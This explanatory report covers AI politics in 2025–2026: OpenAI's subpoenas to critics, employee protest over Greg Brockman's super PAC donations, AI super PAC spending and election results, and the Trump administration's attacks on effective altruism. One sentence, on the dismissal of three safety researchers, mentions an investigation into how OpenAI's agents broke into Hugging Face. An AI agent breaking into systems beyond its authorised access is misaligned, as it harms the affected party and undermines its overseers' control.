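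Both suspicions had some basis. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million a decade earlier. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. But OpenAI had little reason to suspect several of the other groups. The Midas Project had one employee, Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Encode's court brief included information on its funding, according to Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer who had worked with some of the recipients on a letter against the restructuring.

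Page also pointed out that companies have no general right to learn who funds their critics. OpenAI could seek information relevant to its claim that Musk was harassing it, but the requests had to be narrow. Kwon replied that "all documents" is standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. That fairly describes litigation between large companies, but it is less reassuring to a group with three full-time staff, which has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate.

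The journalist Timothy Lee, who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is harder to accept because Kwon defended the requests as routine after critics had objected to them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

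OpenAI learned very little. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Kwon said most of the company's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the magistrate judge had blocked further inquiries in late August into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta played in it. The judge was uneasy about how much OpenAI was seeking, but the ruling did not address the groups' lobbying. No public evidence has emerged that Musk was behind SB 53 or the campaigns against the restructuring.

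Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but Johnston could not get legal insurance for The Midas Project, and at least one insurer cited the dispute. The subpoenas don't seem to have changed either policy fight. SB 53 became law, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally approved the restructuring that October, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas had distracted people from the restructuring.

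### The staff protest over Leading the Future

The next conflict was between OpenAI's staff and its president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC network Leading the Future had said Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that federal filings show each of them gave $12.5 million. The couple also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, which is why some accounts put their political giving at $50 million.

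Newspapers published the internal messages about this in the autumn of 2026, but the main exchange, which had been building for months, took place in May and June. In February Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that the company would not give to super PACs. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane explained to CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending.

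That didn't satisfy employees, who could see their president's name among the donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May where they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the group. They were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill.

On 1 June Kwon gave staff a preview of a public statement, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages. The statement, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington,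 said congressional offices routinely explained what "OpenAI wants" by describing what Leading the Future wanted.

About ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction, and that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". The couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and published parts of it on 30 September. Yildirim (2026) quotes the fullest version in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

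Semafor's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back out. His message partly supports this, since the only reason it gives is the effect on the company and its people. He did not say he had changed his mind about AI policy. But *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) notes that Leading the Future had told the Times the second payment would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already at least a month late before the May meeting. Staff may have complained earlier in private, but Brockman may also have been hesitating for his own reasons. He told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

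Staff protest was probably one of several causes. Leading the Future had also become unpopular with the public, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*. The protest had limited practical effect on the super PAC, since Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given twice as much as the Brockmans.

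### What Lehane did

OpenAI says Lehane was consulted when Leading the Future was starting up and is not currently involved. Other accounts give him a larger role. According to Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, the Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist took part in the first conversations, and Wired reported that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Lehane had earlier helped create Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's main spokesman.

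The claim that OpenAI itself pays for the network is based on text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit. On 3 May he told Transformer that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", through Vlasto and co-leader Zac Moffat. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

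These statements are easiest to reconcile if Leamer was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his nonprofit, Build American AI, so Brockman's money could have reached it without a direct donation. Public filings can't confirm this because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors.

Policy changes are weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence on the network. After OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both. OpenAI may have had some influence, but the legislatures had already passed both bills, so the network gave up very little by supporting them.

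The main claims about this affair vary a good deal in how well other evidence supports them:

| Claim | Who supplied it, and their possible interest | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more | Unidentified, but presumably someone with access to OpenAI's Slack. The super PAC's critics would want this known, and so might Brockman's allies once the group was unpopular | Filings show no second payment by the end of June; Brockman's representative would not comment |
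| Staff confronted Lehane in May | An unnamed OpenAI employee, probably one who disliked the super PAC | Fearn also reports the meeting |
| Lehane helped create the super PAC | Several news reports, some based on interviews with him | OpenAI admits he gave advice |
| Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead it | Unnamed people in AI policy, some of whom may work for rival groups | None, though neither organisation denied it |
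| OpenAI is a "corporate funder" | Leamer, who may have wanted his backing to sound impressive | None; both organisations deny it |

Lovely also has a point of view. *Obsolete* accuses OpenAI's leaders of wanting to kill regulation "using any means necessary". That is a reason to be cautious about the headline, but not about Brockman's words, which the Times obtained and published first.

### Employees who paid for the other side

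In July, Wired reported that seven current OpenAI staff had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Gabriel Wu gave $205,000 of this between them, according to filings. For the rest, Wired relied on Guardrails Alliance, which benefits from publicising dissent at OpenAI. The group said Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe had given $5,000 each.

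Cerón Uribe, who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000, or about 93% of the total. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting the unsuccessful congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Cerón Uribe told Wired that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

In federal filings up to June, Mission Local counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 who gave California's Scott Wiener $93,000. It found no employees who matched Brockman's support for Leading the Future. At Anthropic, the staff and the chief executive were on the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards, and five of his employees gave $2.2 million between them.

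The Brockmans' $25 million was more than 100 times what the seven employees gave Guardrails Alliance. The donations are weak evidence of what most of OpenAI's staff think, because so few people made them. The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, is better evidence. That figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who have their own quarrel with the company.

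Staff had more power than their donations suggest because they were hard to replace. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have scarce talent and presumably secure jobs. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used that power to bring Altman back. By 2026 some of them were using it to oppose the political spending of Brockman, who had resigned in solidarity with Altman.

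### Why OpenAI's conflicts are so visible

That security has limits. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. At least two had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not punished them for raising concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

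The three researchers denied mishandling information or being the source of a leak to the press, and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without seeing what they shared and what the rules allowed. If the researchers are right about the fear, fewer internal messages will reach reporters, and the company could look more united than it is.

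Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice soon after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, spoke about it publicly. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

Leaked messages are also incomplete. Whoever passed on Brockman's message chose that one, and reporters chose which sentences to print. Documents from lawsuits are selective too, because each side's lawyers look for whatever helps their client. Musk's lawyers, for example, had good reason to ask about Altman's honesty but no reason to collect examples of his good management.

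The greatest distortion probably comes from which organisations leak. OpenAI has thousands of employees who disagree about regulation, and a billionaire has sued it. An investment firm whose partners all want light rules, or a foundation whose staff all worry about catastrophe, has few people with a motive to expose its messages. No comparable set of internal messages has come out of Andreessen Horowitz or Coefficient Giving, so almost nothing is known about how either discusses politics in private.

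## Super PAC money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the network that embarrassed OpenAI's staff, announced at its launch in August 2025 that it had $100 million and promised to oppose candidates who stood in the way of AI's growth. Its opponents then set up their own networks. Super PACs must report their donors and campaign spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the public record is fuller here than for any other part of the fight over AI policy. By election day, groups that favour AI regulation had spent more on congressional races than the tech right had, but the filings and results give little reason to think that either side's money decided many of those races.

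### Protect Our Future and Fairshake

EA-linked money first entered congressional elections on a large scale in 2022. The billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that backed Democrats in primaries and named pandemic prevention as its main cause. It spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon from the EA movement who had worked on AI policy. Flynn's rivals made Bankman-Fried's money a campaign issue, and Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat him by about two to one.

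Cryptocurrency companies had more success in 2024 with Fairshake. It raised a huge sum, gave money to friendly candidates through separate arms for each party, and attacked a few prominent critics as a warning to the rest. Most of its advertisements did not mention crypto. Its biggest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. But members of Congress could not know whether Fairshake had made the difference, and few wanted to risk being its next target.

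Leading the Future closely copied this design, as Moore (2025) pointed out within days of the launch in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Like Fairshake, it combined super PACs with nonprofits. Its two leaders gave it contacts in both parties. Josh Vlasto, who came from Fairshake, had once been Chuck Schumer's press secretary, and his co-leader ran a Republican digital firm.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

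Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million and then held back the rest of their pledge. Donors who gave less included Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor.

A network that supports both parties has to attack some candidates, and each attack offends some of its own donors, as happened with Conway. In August 2024 he broke with Fairshake, to which he had given $500,000, because it bought $12 million of advertising against Brown just before a meeting at which Conway hoped to win Schumer's help with a crypto bill. A year later he joined the same investors in Leading the Future. By October 2026 his spokesman was saying that Conway regretted ever giving it money, Hashim and Irwin report.

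Leading the Future works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm is Build American AI. In 2026 Leading the Future added Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres. That September, Moore reported that a dark money group backed by Andreessen and Brockman said it had $50 million for campaigns supporting data centres, beginning in three battleground states. Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, spent separately on Republican Senate candidates.

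The network reported no new donations between July and September 2026 but kept spending. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million on campaigns, and estimates of its remaining cash that month ranged from just over $20 million to $34 million. The three largest gifts alone came to $75 million, so at least $12 million must have gone to things that don't count as campaign spending in federal races, possibly salaries, research, state elections or transfers to a nonprofit.

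### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First to counter Leading the Future a few months after that group appeared. Carson also helped found Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has a super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors.

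Anthropic chose to disclose its own gifts. According to Gage, it gave the nonprofit $40 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) explains that the company gave its money on the condition that nobody use it on elections.

That condition still allows a lot of political work. A nonprofit may lobby, commission polls and run "issue" advertisements, which can praise a politician for supporting an AI bill as long as they don't ask anyone to vote for that politician. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's lobbying and polling, the nonprofit can also use other donors' money for campaigns. The restriction therefore makes it wrong to add Anthropic's $40 million to the election totals, but the gift may still have affected how much the network could spend.

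Individuals at Anthropic gave to campaigns directly. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift in July. His gift and those from five of his employees add up to less than a quarter of what Public First spent on a single New York primary, so most of the network's campaign money came from elsewhere. People at the company give to different causes, and co-founder Tom Brown recently began donating to Republican ones, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026).

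Public First also had allies. Chris Larsen, who made a fortune in crypto as a co-founder of Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses mostly on AI regulation. Dream NYC took money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Two other groups are often counted with the safety network but belong to the left populists. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together, which attacks Republicans over AI. Guardrails Alliance wants to make it embarrassing for candidates to take the AI industry's money. These groups overlap somewhat with the safety network, since a safety researcher at OpenAI was among Guardrails Alliance's large donors. Still, counting them as effective altruists would greatly exaggerate how much of the money came from that movement.

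### The payments to Delaware companies

Super PACs must report both their donors and the recipients of their spending. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission were hiding who received their money. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that each super PAC had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, for a total of over $10 million in the first months of the year. Both corporations had registered on the same day in 2025, and both listed mail centres as their addresses.

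By October the sum was more than $30 million across the network, according to Intercept findings cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is slightly more than the network's reported campaign spending, which suggests the companies also did other kinds of work. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

Campaign Legal Center argues in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that such new and unknown companies couldn't have supplied everything listed in the reports, from advertisements to messages to voters. It infers that they passed the work to established firms, and argues that federal law therefore requires the super PACs to name those firms.

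The facts look suspicious, but the legal outcome is uncertain. Campaigns routinely hire consultants who hire subcontractors, and the FEC doesn't usually ask campaigns to name every subcontractor. The complaint therefore depends on showing that the two companies exist only to pass money on. In 2022 the commissioners split evenly over a similar complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign and took no action.

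The network's large donors are already public. The complaint concerns its suppliers, which also matter for judging influence. If voters and reporters knew which firm made an advertisement, they could see which candidates and companies it works for, and whether its staff might be passing information between them. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that the purpose was to conceal how the super PACs were really spending their money.

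### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly, as its first major target. He was running for the open House seat in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to go to Congress.

The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, by Sledge's count, or 42% of their spending on primaries nationwide. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million of that. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, which would bring the total to $23 million. Stan's figure may include spending by some of Public First's allies. By either count, the safety side spent at least 50% more than its opponents.

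An early advertisement from Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act. Later ones attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. That message suited Manhattan Democrats in Trump's second term, but it had nothing to do with AI safety, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Bores said he had left the company because of its immigration work.

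The network also tailored its message to the audience elsewhere. Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either line were not expressing a view on AI, so even a victory would be weak evidence of what they wanted Congress to do about AI.

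Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who had once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the congressman giving up the seat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn he called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent more than a quarter of its campaign money opposing Bores, but the winner also supported strict rules.

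Its donors could still have counted that as a success if they aimed to frighten other legislators, but there was little sign of this the following month. In July, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, and JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, although the legislature had already passed it. Bores told The Intercept, according to Bot Mutiny, that he thinks all that money made AI a more prominent issue.

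The primary was not a good result for Public First either. Like Protect Our Future in Oregon four years earlier, it spent more than anyone else on a candidate with expert knowledge of its main issue, and he came second. The result does not show whether Bores would have won without the attacks or done much worse without the help. Both campaigns were enormous for one district, and their effects could have largely cancelled out.

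### Results in November

Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The table shows how the networks did in the contests that attracted attention, drawn mainly from Gage's list of 6 November. The figures for Alliance for a Better Future come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Network | Results it wanted | Results it did not want |
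|---|---|---|
| **Tech right** | | |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida 25th) won, as did its candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana 1st) and Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina 1st) lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None of those listed | Susan Collins (R, Maine), Mike Rogers (R, Michigan), Ashley Hinson (R, Iowa) and Roger Marshall (R, Kansas) lost Senate races |
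| **AI safety** | | |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (D, California 11th) and Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) won | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (R, Florida 25th) and Alex Mealer (R, Texas 9th) lost |
| **Left populists** | | |
| Tomorrow Together | All six of its targets lost, including the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall | None |
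| Guardrails Alliance | All five of its targets lost: Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (R, Arizona 1st) and Jimmy Gomez (D, California 34th) | None |

Many accounts give the populists' record as 11 out of 11, but both groups targeted Husted, so they opposed ten people.

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Published figures for the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some include her primary runoff. The network's Republican arm also spent $590,428 on Flint.

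Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That claim depends on treating Florida's 25th district as uncompetitive. The network backed Moskowitz there, while Public First backed his Republican opponent, Singer. The claim also depends on counting the network's support for Buckhout as general-election support, although White records the $509,000 as support in her primary, which she won. Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her.

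Public First's losses need a similar qualification. Its $960,000 for Marques also went into a primary. Republicans had redrawn that district and both of the Texas districts to favour their party. The network probably expected these candidates to be safe once nominated, and hoped for grateful Republicans in the next Congress. The Democratic victory was too large for that plan to work.

Wiener's victory may matter most to the safety network, because he wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, as San Francisco's representative in the House. In October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. But Wiener had represented the city in the state Senate for almost a decade and did not need outside groups to introduce him to voters.

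### Why the published totals differ

News reports put AI election spending at anywhere from about $50 million to $250 million. Most of the difference comes from the dates and definitions they used.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge, 29 October | Spending on primaries by Leading the Future and Public First |
| $72.3 million | Gage, 6 November | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs on all sides |
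| $79 million | White's tracker, 5 November | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests |
| $170 million | White, 13 November | Spending by crypto groups |
| $250 million | White, 4 and 13 November | AI and crypto together |

White's AI and crypto figures add up to $249 million, so the largest total is mostly crypto money. That total includes $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

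The gap between $72.3 million and $79 million is harder to explain. Gage took the lower figure from a tracker run by the news site Transformer, and the two trackers probably differ in which committees they count as AI groups. The lower total may also be incomplete. It includes $27.9 million from the tech right, yet Hashim and Irwin of Transformer had put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million three weeks earlier.

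A sixth figure measures donations, which the recipients may not have spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million by late September, including gifts to nonprofits. The total combines donations from people who want to block AI rules with donations from people who want to pass them, because the Campaign Legal Center objects to large political donations whatever their purpose.

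Groups that favour regulation account for $44.4 million of the $72.3 million total, about 60% more than the tech right. The populists' share of that $44.4 million seems small. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending in October, and Guardrails Alliance had by then spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates. Most of the rest presumably came from Public First and its allies. The tech right raised more than the safety side reported spending, but left much of it unspent.

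### How to win 92% of races

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of about 92%. White divided the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |

These add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly different from Fairshake's own count. If Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its success rate would still have been 80%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates, because the competitive races were by far the most expensive.

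A super PAC can cheaply reward friends in Congress and make itself look powerful by giving small amounts to dozens of candidates who are sure to win. This method had worked well for the industry before. White found that 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning.

Leading the Future did much the same in the autumn of 2026. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Its final total was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Some of this spending is hard to connect with its aims. For example, it spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

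It won one of four contested races if Moskowitz is counted, and none of three if he isn't. If it had also backed 20 candidates in safe seats and all of them had won, it could have claimed 21 wins in 24, or 88%, without doing any better in the contested races.

Public First won five of its nine listed contests, or 56%, the same rate as Fairshake in competitive races. Wiener's race inflates Public First's rate, since his district would have elected a Democrat in any year. But the comparison is also unfair to Public First, because most of the network's Republicans ran in districts drawn for them to win, and its record would probably have looked excellent in a normal year.

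### Did the money change any results?

Party explains the results much better than AI money does. Together, Leading the Future and Public First backed 13 candidates in the contests listed above. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The exception, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gets 12 of the 13 results right, while predicting that every Public First candidate would win and every Leading the Future candidate would lose gets eight.

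Other spenders had the same experience, as PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) shows by measuring how much of each group's general-election money backed winners:

| Group | Spending in decided races | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|
| WinSenate (Democratic) | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP (Democratic, House) | $275.8 million | 91% |
| Defend American Jobs (Fairshake's Republican arm) | $72.5 million | 22% |
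| CLF (Republican, House) | $221.5 million | 4% |
| SLF PAC (Republican, Senate) | $345.1 million | 3% |

Groups that backed Republicans in close races did badly in 2026, whatever they thought about AI, so the 30-fold gap between WinSenate and SLF doesn't measure the relative skill of their strategists. The same caution applies to the populists' perfect record, because nine of their ten targets were Republicans. The tenth, Gomez, was a Democratic incumbent in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles, so the national swing can't account for his defeat, though local discontent might.

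The AI networks also spent little compared with other groups. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion in the general-election races that PaidForPolitics had counted by mid-November, and Leading the Future's $10 million was about 0.3% of that. Texas PAC put $181.9 million into a single race and lost. A few hundred thousand dollars from an AI super PAC is unlikely to have decided a House race in which the parties were spending many times as much.

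Money is more likely to matter in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, many know little about the candidates, and fewer groups advertise. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million, about 6.5% of all outside spending on primaries, and most of it went to a handful of races. Several of their candidates won nominations, including Graham, Buckhout and Marques. Rutinel won his after You Can Push Back spent $977,000 to help him. Crypto groups also did best at this stage. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million backed winners.

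These victories are still weak evidence, because strategists prefer candidates who already look strong. PaidForPolitics found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, but donors also tend to back likely winners. A fairer test would compare candidates with similar poll numbers before the advertising began, only some of whom received AI money. Even that test might be inconclusive, because there are so few competitive races.

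### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on restricting or banning data centres, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city charter, and those of Perry, Ohio, put conditions on companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

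The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how united the country is, because measures like these get onto the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. Towns that welcome a data centre rarely vote on one. But the result is far too one-sided to dismiss, and it held both in places that usually vote Republican and in places that don't.

Anger about data centres probably also helped Democrats running for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits it with helping them win. Candidates thought the issue would help them, since Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against data centres or the tech industry. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year, so this doesn't prove that the advertisements moved votes.

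The network's money may have hurt Graham in South Carolina. Building the Future, the super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $400,000 supporting her while her opponent was attacking her as the data-centre candidate. The spending made that label easier to believe. Her reputation doesn't fully explain her loss, however, because several Republican senators without it also lost.

These votes were not a direct victory for effective altruists. People who voted for the bans were mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs. Public First wants binding rules for frontier models, and a town can stop a data centre without making any model safer. But the votes weakened Leading the Future's threat to punish politicians who regulate AI, because they showed those politicians that many voters would support them for it.

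### What the networks said afterwards

Leading the Future described 2026 as the start of a longer campaign. In a statement quoted by Gage, it promised to continue for several elections and said that 2028 would "show who actually cares". It has just over $20 million left. Sam Altman, however, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Carson, speaking for Public First, said, "We showed our might." According to Stan, the network called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Carson's claim is hard to support, since the candidate the network spent the most on lost in June and four of the five Republicans it backed lost in November. The claim about the industry is fairer, but voters dealt that blow mainly by electing Democrats and banning data centres.

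Three weeks before the vote, Hashim and Irwin had argued that Leading the Future alienated its donors, provoked AI companies' employees into funding the opposition and, above all, failed to foresee that accidents involving AI would make voters want regulation. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who thinks the companies underestimated how much the public despises data centres. Both explanations fit the network's retreat to safe seats, but they explain its defeats less well, since it would probably have suffered them in such a year even with a popular message.

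The published totals for AI groups all date from before 3 December, when super PACs had to file their post-election reports. These reports cover 15 October to 23 November and list late donors and payments that don't appear in the notices groups file during a campaign. They should show how Building the Future, which had reported no donations by the end of September, paid for its advertisements in South Carolina, but they won't identify anyone who gave through a nonprofit.

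The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, shows that the group paid out $170.7 million in those weeks, more than twice what every AI super PAC spent during the whole election cycle. It had $3.5 million left.

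## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

Super PACs spent millions in 2026 on advertisements that often did not mention AI, while Trump's officials blamed the public's fear of AI on effective altruism by name, though few voters had heard of the movement. Their accusation changed as it spread. In 2025 David Sacks accused one company of greed, and by September 2026 the Defense Department was contrasting the whole movement with "Americanism".

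### From one company to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had compared AI to a mysterious creature. Sacks also blamed the company for the spread of state AI laws. Clark said he found the attack perplexing, and a week later Dario Amodei published a longer reply. Amodei listed the points on which Anthropic agreed with Trump, noted that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and cited a $200 million Pentagon contract as evidence of Anthropic's commitment to national security.

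A month later, Fortune (2025) reports, Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few EA donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Sacks called these groups the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

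Sacks was mostly right about the funding. A few EA-linked donors do pay for much of the AI safety network, though Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed three years earlier. But donors can fund hundreds of groups without changing public opinion, and people had reasons to distrust AI that were unrelated to think tanks, such as their jobs and electricity bills. To show that the groups caused this distrust, Sacks would have needed evidence that it grew where or when they spent money.

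The industry's allies apparently also paid for favorable posts on social media. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment, but one that did named Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit. Model Republic inferred most of the payments, and it has its own interest in the matter because it is a publication of The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed.

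Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that by May 2026 a Breitbart columnist was warning of EA's "sinister globalist goal". Around the same time, some of Trump's allies used the effective altruist label against other Trump supporters. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI within Trump's movement. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed its letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists had played a role in the group's origins, so some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front for rich donors. That suspicion could hurt Bannon even though he is not an effective altruist.

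### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

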